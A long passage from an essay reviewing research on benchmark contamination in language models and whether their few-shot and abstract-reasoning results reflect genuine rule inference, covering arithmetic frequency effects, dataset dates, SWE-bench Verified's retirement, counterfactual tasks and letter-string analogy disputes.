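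Many matches were harmless. In three reading tests, over 90% of the items were suspected of overlapping with the training data, but in every match the team inspected, the training data contained only the passage, without the questions and answers. LAMBADA had substantial genuine overlap, but the model's score on the clean items was within half a point of its score on the full test.

The result for PIQA, the test of practical common sense, was less clear. The suspect items made up 29% of the test, and the clean score was 3 points below the full score. Because the full score averages clean and suspect items, GPT-3 must have done about 10 points better on the suspect ones (3 ÷ 0.29). That gap suggests memorisation, but Brown and colleagues thought the suspect items were probably just easier, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, had a similar drop. They couldn't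 prove this, and marked the result with an asterisk.

The check is decent evidence that GPT-3 didn't get most of its scores by recalling test items. But it would have missed paraphrased items. It also wasn't designed to find solved examples of the same task, so a training set full of sums, quiz questions and translated sentences that weren't in the tests would have passed.

### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

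Brown and colleagues found hardly any of their test sums in the training text, and concluded that GPT-3 wasn't reciting answers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether accuracy depended on how often each number occurred in the training text. GPT-3's training data is secret, so they mainly used GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text. They had it add or multiply two numbers, the first up to about 100 and the second from 1 to 50. Their frequency gap is the accuracy on the most common tenth of the first numbers minus the accuracy on the rarest tenth. In half of the tests they replaced the word "plus" or "times" with "#", so that only the demonstrations showed which operation to use.

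| Question put to GPT-J | Accuracy with 2 demonstrations (%) | Frequency gap (points) | Accuracy with 16 (%) | Frequency gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 plus 18 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| 23 times 18 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| 23 # 18, meaning plus | 7.8 | 18.1 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| 23 # 18, meaning times | 3.1 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 39.6 |

GPT-J multiplied common numbers far more accurately than rare ones, although even the rare ones occurred on the order of millions of times. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with training, because common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easy. Razeghi and colleagues acknowledge that such confounders may exist and make no causal claim. However, size and roundness less easily explain why GPT-J did over 20 points better with 24 than with 23.

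The gap between common and rare cases disappeared when the rule was simple enough. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-J was perfect at converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. In converting minutes to seconds, it reached 58.4%, and the gap was 83 points. Razeghi and colleagues argue that nobody should claim that a model reasons until its accuracy stops depending on frequency in the training data. This may be too strict, since a person can know 12 × 12 by heart, stumble over 17 × 13 and still understand multiplication. But the results suggest that much of GPT-J's skill at multiplication came from practice with particular numbers.

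The "#" results bear on nostalgebraist's question about what the demonstrations in GPT-3's arithmetic tests were for. Sixteen solved examples make it clear that "#" means plus. GPT-J could add, since it scored 88.6% with the word "plus", but it scored only 26.2% with "#". It had relied on the word to identify the task, and it was poor at identifying a task from examples alone, even one it could do well. GPT-J is small and old, and a larger model might do much better.

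Razeghi and colleagues also report that the gap grew with more demonstrations on the "#" questions and most of the conversions. They interpret this as a sign that demonstrations direct the model towards patterns from its training. Part of this growth is unavoidable, because an accuracy of only 3% leaves little room for a gap.

### Datasets older and newer than the model

Solved examples of a task are harder to search for than test items, because they can come from anywhere and take any form. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, relied mainly on dates, since a model should not have trained on examples from a dataset released after its training data was collected. They tested 12 models (the original GPT-3, four of its successors and seven open models) on 16 classification datasets from 2009 to 2023. In each case they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, which is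 the score from always giving the most common answer. If 60% of the correct answers are "no", the baseline is 60%.

The models beat the baseline much more often on datasets older than their training data. On newer datasets with no other sign of exposure, they almost never beat it by a statistically significant margin, with or without demonstrations. The one exception was an early successor of GPT-3 on a set of news sentences labelled by sentiment. Taken at face value, this means that the few-shot classification successes of that generation of models depended on earlier exposure to the tasks.

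A rival explanation is that newer datasets are harder. Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models and found that, across the remaining datasets, the year of release accounted for only 0.1% of the variation in fine-tuned models' accuracy (R² = 0.001). This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, but newer datasets could still be much harder for prompted models, even without any contamination. A fine-tuned model has many labelled examples from which to work out what the labels mean, while a prompted model has only a handful. Several of the newer datasets come from specialised fields, such as legal wills and central-bank statements, and a handful of examples may not make their labels as clear as "positive" and "negative".

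The cleanest comparison would use one dataset to test both models that could have seen it and models that couldn't. Li and Flanigan report that the pattern holds across models whose training data was collected at different dates, but their data allows few such comparisons. Nine of the datasets were older than every model's training data and three were newer than all of it, which leaves only four that some models could have seen and others couldn't.

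Li and Flanigan's more direct evidence is mixed. Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, had 33 examples resembling the RTE inference task in its fine-tuning data and scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on RTE. But Vicuna also gained 10.3 points on a second dataset, and Alpaca, another model fine-tuned from LLaMA, gained 24.2 points on a third, though neither model's fine-tuning data had matching examples for those tasks. Li and Flanigan also asked models to write out training examples for each task, and GPT-3.5 did so for all nine of the oldest datasets. They accepted any example of the task, not only exact copies, so a capable model could have written a new one.

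One of the 12 models, text-davinci-002, also readily followed flipped labels in Wei and colleagues' experiments. The two findings are compatible if the model could attach new labels to a distinction it already knew, such as good and bad reviews, but struggled to learn an unfamiliar distinction from a few examples. All 12 models date from early 2023 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

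### Training on the test task

Developers also prepare models for tests without using any of the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters, using 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They divided the models at November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention practices such as including instructions and answers in pretraining data. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

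accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and α is how steeply they then rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computation.

This advantage was 7 points on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the advantage almost vanished.

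| Benchmark and format | Advantage of newer models (points) | Difference after equal fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered options | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, written answers | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows come from a test of whether newer models had memorised items or practised the format. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the usual cloze format, but they had an advantage of more than 11 points when the experimenters listed the same options beside letters. Switching MMLU from lettered options to the cloze format reduced their 7-point advantage to an insignificant difference. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models seem to have been better at answering by letter without necessarily knowing more.

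Every MMLU and GSM8K prompt contained five demonstrations. Some older models could not pick up the multiple-choice format from the five examples they were given, and scored no better than chance until they had been trained on many thousands. A newer model's high "five-shot" score may be due more to practice during pretraining than to the five examples in its prompt.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that training on the test task is not malpractice. It doesn't require leaked answers, and training a model to answer questions makes it more useful to people who ask them. Some of this training isn't deliberate. Google and Meta chose the training data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing the benchmark scores of different mixtures, which favours text that resembles the tests. The paper compares training on the test task to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which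 is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

The analogy works well for comparing finished models. It supports a few-shot claim less well, because testing models after equal preparation shows which is better after thousands of examples, not which needs the fewest. In mathematics, it is also hard to separate practice for the test from learning the subject, since training on 600,000 solved problems involves a lot of both.

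Practice also changed how suddenly scores rose with scale, a point of dispute in 2020. The older models' MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10²² pretraining operations. After 64,000 practice examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰, less than a tenth of that. Some apparently sudden gains in ability may therefore reflect the size at which models can handle the test's format without special practice.

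### Paraphrases and equivalent problems

Filters like GPT-3's look for shared runs of words, so they can miss a programming problem that appears in the training data in entirely different words. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that online discussions, synthetic data and fragments of solutions can still hint at an answer after a developer has deleted the original question from the training data.

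In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such equivalents in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They covered 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages. A program found the training passages closest in meaning to each test item, and language models judged whether learning to solve the passage's problem would be enough to solve the test item. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test from the programming contest site CodeForces. GPT-3's 13-word rule would have caught only 6.1% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.1% of the MBPP equivalents.

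The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds, because some of the exercises are so common. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several such functions. The CodeForces figure depends on the judges making very few mistakes, because they checked at least 100 candidates per problem. With a false-match rate of 1%, a problem with no real equivalent would have a 63% chance of appearing to have one. A second, stronger judge reviewed the matches to reduce this risk. A more cautious estimate counts only the closest passage to each problem, which was an equivalent for 28% of the problems.

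To test how equivalents affect a score, Spiesberger and colleagues rewrote half of the 250 items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the new versions with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves of the test, including the half they had not rewritten. Fine-tuning on text that was merely similar to the puzzles barely helped. The model had learned how to do this type of puzzle, as one would expect from training on solved examples, and filtering every test item out of the training data would not prevent that.

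That learning extended further in some subjects than in others. Scores on a second set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. Training on equivalents of MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks like ordinary progress in programming.

In a further experiment with less exposure, a training set of 10,000 examples included four equivalents of each of 125 MuSR items. Three models trained on it scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than models trained on clean data. Spiesberger and colleagues call this rate of exposure natural, but they estimated it from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common, and they found no equivalents of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. The experiment shows that modest exposure can raise scores,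 but not that MuSR scores in general are inflated by 10 to 11 points.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults from 12 open-source Python projects, is the best-known recent example of a benchmark undermined by exposure in training. The model gets a project's code and a description of the fault, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The research group Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

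OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task, varying the approach to elicit what they had memorized. Each reproduced the original fix or details of the task's text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. The hidden tests for another task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

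Faulty tests made this knowledge more useful, because a model that remembered the original repairs could pass where a better programmer would fail. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, often because the tests checked for details that the description left out. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for improvement through programming skill alone.

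OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the same questioning revealed fewer and milder cases of exposure. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, so a newer benchmark with less exposure can still be a poor test.

### What outsiders can prove

Most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests they report, according to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. Outsiders can't measure the overlap directly without the data, but they can look for signs of it in a model's behaviour. If a model reproduces a long and arbitrary piece of text, such as the exact wording of a programmer's comment, it was almost certainly trained on that text, though this doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score. A failure to reproduce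 text doesn't rule out exposure, because a model may have learned from text that it can't recite.

Accurate dates can rule out exposure to test items, but the dates aren't always certain. Researchers tried the central-bank dataset on GPT-3 models before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then trained on the submitted data. Even a new test may use a task and format that the model met in training. Fine-tuning can reveal unequal practice without access to the training data, but only in models that outsiders can train.

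Developers can check much more than outsiders can. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared each of its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact copies, near copies and similar meanings. The comparison did not cover the data used earlier to train the underlying model. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the test. This would help with leaked test items, but a few-shot claim also requires that the model had little earlier practice at the task. When the training data is secret, outsiders can sometimes prove that a model had such practice, but they can hardly ever prove that it had none.

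## Tests that use unfamiliar rules

When a model's training data is secret, testers can use a rule that nobody is likely to have written down before. If they give a familiar arithmetic sign a new meaning, training on millions of ordinary sums should help little, and a model that still answers correctly must have taken the rule from the prompt. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may have missed the rule, or found it and then miscounted, misread the input or answered in the wrong form.

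### Made-up arithmetic

In 2020, nostalgebraist proposed testing GPT-3 on fake arithmetic, in reply to a commenter who had asked what would count as evidence against general reasoning in the model. The three predictions were that a general reasoner would do nearly as well as on real sums, would do far better than chance, and would be affected more by the invented system's complexity than by its similarity to arithmetic. The commenter suggested using a neutral sign such as @ and telling the model that the operation was invented, so that it wouldn't mistake the task for ordinary sums.

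Suppose a prompt contains three demonstrations, 2 @ 2 = 6, 3 @ 3 = 9 and 1 @ 4 = 6, and then asks for 3 @ 5. These are the results of four simple rules:

| Rule for a @ b | 2 @ 2 | 3 @ 3 | 1 @ 4 | 3 @ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| a × b + 2 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| a + 2b | 6 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 2a + b | 6 | 9 | 6 | 11 |

All four rules fit the first demonstration. The second eliminates a + b + 2 and a × b + 2. The other two rules give the same result whenever a and b are equal, so fifty more demonstrations like 7 @ 7 = 21 wouldn't help to choose between them. A model that answered 13 after two demonstrations would be reasoning as well as one that answered 11. The third demonstration leaves only 2a + b, so the answer is 11.

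But more complicated rules still fit all three demonstrations. One is 2a + b + (a − b)(b − 4), which gives 9 for the question. No finite list of examples can exclude every such rule, so a test with an invented rule depends on the model tending towards simple rules, as the tester does. If the prompt also gave the rule's form, pa + qb + r, the three demonstrations would be enough to calculate p, q and r.

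The prediction about complexity is useful because a very simple rule, such as "always give the second number", can look nothing like arithmetic. In nostalgebraist's version of addition, 52 means 37. A tester using it would have to score the few questions containing 52 separately, because a model that used ordinary addition would get all the others right.

Razeghi and colleagues ran a test close to nostalgebraist's when they replaced "plus" with "#" in the sums they gave GPT-J, a much smaller model than GPT-3. GPT-J lost more accuracy than a general reasoner should from a change of sign.

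### Six invented words

The GPT-3 paper did test invented material, but with words instead of sums. In one trial, the prompt defined doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and GPT-3 had to use the word in a sentence. It wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". The task resembles the wug test, in which psychologists give children a made-up noun and ask for its plural. nostalgebraist found this result more remarkable than most others in the paper, and was puzzled that Brown and colleagues had run only six trials when they had measured some 40 other tasks properly.

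GPT-3 succeeded in all six. A model with a 61% success rate would get all six right about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 100%. Different sentences can also be correct, so someone has to judge whether each one uses the word properly.

Even a single success is informative, because GPT-3 can't have learned the meaning of a newly invented word in training. It took the meaning from the prompt and made the word plural, which the prompt hadn't done. But the prompt defined the word, so GPT-3 didn't have to infer anything from examples. nostalgebraist later said the invented words were irrelevant to the argument about arithmetic, which was about whether GPT-3 could learn formal systems unrelated to English.

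### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed one convention in each, keeping the general procedure the same. In one task, the models had to add two-digit numbers in base nine, which has no digit 9. To add 27 and 62, one adds 7 and 2 to get nine, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100 instead of 89. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and guitars with retuned strings.

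The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, in versions from early 2023. With or without step-by-step reasoning, they usually did better than guessing on the altered tasks but much worse than on the standard ones. The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds* reports that GPT-4's accuracy in two-digit addition was over 95% in base ten and under 20% in base nine.

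A model could fail simply because it ignored the new convention. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question whose answer differs between the two conventions. For base nine, they asked which number follows a given one (10 follows 8). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so it could generally recognize the new convention but couldn't reliably carry out the task under it.

Familiarity seems to explain much of this. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with the popular drop D. But models that were better at the standard tasks were mostly better at the altered ones too, and GPT-4's accuracy in every base fell as the numbers got longer. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist. This seems fair, and it means that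 a high score on ordinary addition is some evidence of a general ability to add, but overstates it.

Altered tasks can also be harder in themselves. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. Wu and colleagues suspected that people would also do worse on altered tasks under time pressure but would manage given enough time, though they did not test any people.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence of few-shot ability is that the prompts stated the new rule. It therefore mostly tested whether a model could apply an unfamiliar rule, which is easier to test than whether it can discover one. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked additions as examples. These narrowed the gap between base ten and the other bases, but the improvement was levelling off by 16 examples, and the gap remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16. The prompt already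 named the base, so GPT-4 didn't need the examples to identify the rule. They probably helped by showing how to carry.

Later models also had trouble with small changes. *Recitation over Reasoning* reports that changing one phrase in an elementary-school problem could reduce the performance of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60%. But a problem that differs from a well-known one by a single phrase also tests careful reading, because a model that overlooks the phrase will solve the wrong problem even if its reasoning from there is perfect.

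### Sums disguised as sentences

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) made the distraction much stronger. Each prompt gave a table that replaced the digits and signs with other symbols, then an addition written in them. In one case, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8 and "France" for the plus sign. The sum 34825 + 6071 then became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct response is 40896, in digits or in the new symbols, and a model that answers "Paris" has failed.

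They used the same five sums throughout and asked each one ten times, so every figure below is based on 50 responses.

| What the sum looks like | GPT-4o (% correct) | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of random letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Random words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| A request for a longer answer | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
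| A question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

GPT-4o always recognised that it had to do a sum, but it made more mistakes as the symbols formed more meaningful sentences. The sums themselves were no harder, so the wording must have interfered with the translation or the addition. (The figures for GPT-4o and r1 are identical in four of the five rows. That would be a remarkable coincidence for two such different models, and one of the columns may contain a copying error.)

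De Leeuw and colleagues' results for o1 are poor support for their conclusion that language models have no genuine reasoning capacities. The model answered 247 of 250 prompts correctly, and in the other three it answered the question instead of doing the sum. Some of the disguised sums also contained phrases such as "answer in one word", which a model could easily take for an instruction, as De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge. The prompt also supplied the whole code, so the test measured resistance to distraction and not the ability to infer a rule.

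### Languages drawn at random

Gupta and colleagues did require the model to infer the rule. They generated artificial languages from three-state machines that accept or reject strings of the letters a, b and c. Because they drew the machines at random, the sample didn't favour rules that people find natural and write about.

In the task that is easier to follow, the model got a string with a label after every letter except the last, and had to give the missing label. A label was 1 if the machine would accept the string up to that point and 0 if it wouldn't. For example, if the machine accepts strings with an even number of a's, the prompt might contain "a0b0a1c1a0b", and the right continuation is 0 because the string has three a's. The real prompts had 30 letters and 29 labels. In the other task, the model got 30 accepted strings of ten letters each and had to complete a new one so that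 the machine would accept it.

Gupta and colleagues compared the models with very simple programs called n-grams. To predict a label, a 4-gram program looks for the last three symbols earlier in the prompt and copies whatever usually came next, without inferring the machine's rules. They also ran an exhaustive search, which tries every possible three-state machine and keeps those that fit the examples.

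| Method | Last label (% correct) | Completed string (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant label, or random string | 68.9 | 53.3 |
| 3-gram | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| 4-gram | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| 6-gram | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Exhaustive search | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5, with the machine explained | 96.6 | 87.5 |

Without an explanation of the machine, none of the language models in the study beat the 4-gram program on either task. This poor result would be easy to miss without the simple programs for comparison, because an accuracy of 84% looks respectable even though a program with no understanding gets 91%.

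One of the machines uses a small made-up arithmetic in which the letters a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the label is 1 whenever the running total is divisible by three. Gupta and colleagues read 60 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations for this machine. Claude often reported that an "a" leaves the label unchanged and that a "b" or "c" after a label of 1 leads to a label of 0, which are the kinds of local regularity that a 3-gram program would also use. It never identified the rule as addition in any of the 60 explanations.

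For the last row of the table, the prompt described the machine as a house whose rooms each have red or green walls and three portals with fixed destinations. GPT-5 then matched the exhaustive search on the label task. It could therefore work out the particular machine from 29 labels when the prompt specified the kind of machine, just as three demonstrations are enough for the @ operation once the form of the rule is known. Without the description, it had difficulty choosing a suitable family of rules. The n-gram programs also lacked the description and still did better, so the missing information doesn't excuse GPT-5's lower score.

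Gupta and colleagues concluded that language models have learned many particular languages but no general theory of language. That may have been true of the non-reasoning models, which gained little from an explanation on the label task. The conclusion is too broad for GPT-5, although its results on the second task are mixed. The story about the house raised its score to 87.5%, but a more technical description of the same machine lowered it to 66.0%.

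### Letter strings and the dispute over counting

Solving an analogy puzzle also requires inferring a rule, usually from a single example. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell introduced these letter strings to study how people and programs make analogies. Researchers often call the test zero-shot because the prompt contains no other solved puzzles, but the first pair of strings is in effect one demonstration. That pair also fits other rules, such as "change the last letter to e", so some answers scored as wrong are defensible.

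Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu started the dispute with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They compared GPT-3 with 57 students on a new set of letter strings, and tested it on grids of digits modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test where people find the missing picture in a grid. GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of problem, which Webb and his colleagues took as evidence of an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

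Mitchell objected that the digit grids are easier than Raven's pictures. Somebody who turns a picture into digits has already separated the shapes and picked out the features that matter, which is a large part of the problem for a machine. The objection seems right, and it limits what the grids can show about visual reasoning, but it doesn't explain how GPT-3 found the patterns in the digits.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, raised the possibility that GPT-3 had seen similar letter strings in training, since they appear on many web pages. They therefore put the letters in a new order, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and printed this alphabet at the top of the prompt. They also used steps of two letters instead of one, so x y l k changes to x y l b, because b is two places after k. By the same rule, t n j r should change to t n j a.

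GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of these puzzles right in four of the six types. It did about as well as before only on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting the letters, which both use letters already in the string. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well with the new alphabet as with the old one. Webb had expected the changes to make the puzzles much harder for people too. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Mitchell also found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did much worse on altered alphabets, while people stayed accurate.

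Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new alphabet had introduced a second task. To find the letter two places after k, a model has to locate k in an unfamiliar list and count forward, and language models are bad at counting. A model that infers the rule 90% of the time but then finds the right letter only 25% of the time will score about 22%. A model with those two rates reversed will get the same score, so the score alone can't show whether a model's main difficulty is inferring the rule or finding the letter.

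They tested this by letting a version of GPT-4 write and run code. Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles. The version that could run code did about as well as people, but it solved only 22.5% when told not to run any, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference between the versions. They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, with distances from −2 to 2. It was right 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

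GPT-4 wrote the code itself, without any hint that positions in the alphabet mattered, and used it only to turn letters into numbers, so it must have found the rule in some other way. Its mistakes also resembled people's. In 38% of them, it followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in earlier work.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which answered an early version of this reply, objects that letter strings were meant to study general mechanisms of analogy, not specialised skills like subtracting one letter's position from another's. People solve them without turning letters into numbers. Webb and colleagues argue that people also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them in familiar terms. Whether GPT-4 reasons as people do remains open, but the code experiment convincingly shows that its low scores on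 scrambled alphabets did not establish that it was unable to find the rule. The experiment does not show how the original GPT-3 solved puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, where familiarity could still have helped.

*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) used simpler rules that children should know, such as moving one or two places or repeating a letter. It compared 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models on strings in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The children did not know the Greek letters, so both they and the models had to transfer a rule to new material. This is a better comparison than one with university students alone because it shows whether a rule is hard in general or only for a model.

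### The same test in 2026

Some current models can do these puzzles very well. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five models 1,200 puzzles in Webb's scrambled alphabet.

| Model | Steps of one letter (% correct) | Steps of two letters (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
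| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people in Webb's experiment had averaged with steps of two letters. Hodel and West's students did much better on similar puzzles, so the human standard evidently depends on who takes the test and how the experimenter explains it. Long and colleagues mention no code tools in their set-up. GPT-5.4's accuracy with steps of one letter rose from 89.3% at low reasoning effort to 99.2% at high effort, so more reasoning may have let it do the counting that GPT-4 had needed code for.

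The weaker models' scores varied widely between puzzle types. With steps of two letters, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the puzzles that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, although it averaged about 75% on the other five types. Qwen may have consistently misunderstood what counted as a repair. A general inability to find rules or to count would not easily explain such a low score on one type. But as Long and colleagues rightly say, accuracy alone can't establish the cause.

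GPT-5.4's scores would satisfy nostalgebraist's first two predictions, since they are close to perfect and far above chance. They are weaker evidence on the third, because Long and colleagues tested only one alphabet and didn't systematically vary the complexity of the rules. Webb's puzzles had also been public for some time by 2026, so a model could have trained on them or similar ones. Using a new alphabet for every puzzle would be an easy way to reduce this risk.

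### What counts as an abstract reasoner

A broader dispute concerns the term "abstract reasoner". In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, Gendron, Bao and colleagues collected tasks in which a model has to find a pattern in a few examples and apply it to a new case. In one, the rule is to swap the first two numbers in a list with the next two, so 8, 2, 9, 4, 1, 7 becomes 9, 4, 8, 2, 1, 7. In another, ACRE, the model sees which combinations of objects turn on a light and has to say whether a new combination would turn it on or leave it off, or whether there is too little information to tell. They also used text versions of Raven-style matrices and of the ARC-AGI grid puzzles.

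Scores were mostly low. GPT-4 chose the right answer on 69.7% of the matrices, where guessing gives 12.5%, but on only 27.2% of the ACRE questions written in words, where guessing gives 33%. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help overall. When Gendron and colleagues asked for a program instead of an answer, nearly all the programs ran and produced output in the expected form, but many gave the wrong result. They concluded that the models understood the instructions but failed to recognise the patterns.

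That conclusion is reasonable for the programs but less secure for the direct answers, because some of those scores were lower than guessing would produce. In a task called pointer-value retrieval, the first number in a list gives the later position to look up, and the answer is a single digit. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0% when it answered directly and 15.2% when it wrote programs. Random digits should be right about one time in ten, so the zero suggests that the scoring program couldn't read the answers. The task also requires counting along a list, which Webb and colleagues found to be a weakness with letter strings.

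*What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the tests on one of the open models, LLaMA 2 with 7 billion weights. The model's score rose from 0% to 21.8% on pointer-value retrieval and from 10.8% to 26.4% on the list functions. Yun, Sun and Pavlick attributed these differences to the program that extracted the answers. But most of their scores were still low, and they agreed that the model did badly without further training.

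They then trained only the model's embedding layer, the table that turns each token into numbers for the rest of the network to process, on examples of a task. On most of the tasks, though not the ARC-AGI puzzles, LLaMA 2 then did about as well as a version trained throughout, and it solved some almost perfectly. In another experiment, they kept the language model fixed and trained a new component to feed it pictures of the objects in ACRE. With this component, the model scored 95.5%, compared with 26.4% for the untrained model when it read descriptions in words.

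Yun and colleagues argue that it is too strict to expect an abstract reasoner to handle every input without adaptation. A database program can apply abstract rules and still need its data in a particular format. If adjusting the input is enough to make LLaMA 2 solve the puzzles, the rest of the network must already contain much of what is needed to solve them. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that a thermostat's control mechanism could equally regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. A more intelligent system fits its surroundings too closely to switch jobs so easily, but it can adapt when those surroundings change. On this view, adaptation is a better sign of human-like intelligence than success without preparation.

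There are two reasons for caution about the experiment. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that training may have stored part of the solution in the embedding layer, which is only about 2% of LLaMA 2's weights but still contains about 131 million adjustable numbers. The matrices they used also have a known defect. Their makers created the wrong options by altering the right one, so a trained model can often find the answer by comparing the options without looking at the puzzle.

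Yun and colleagues also tested how well the training carried over to new kinds of matrix. After practice on one kind, LLaMA 2 needed only 80 examples of another to nearly match its performance with the full set of 8,000. Practice with randomly shuffled answers helped almost as much, so most of the benefit came from getting used to the puzzles' vocabulary and little from learning their logic.

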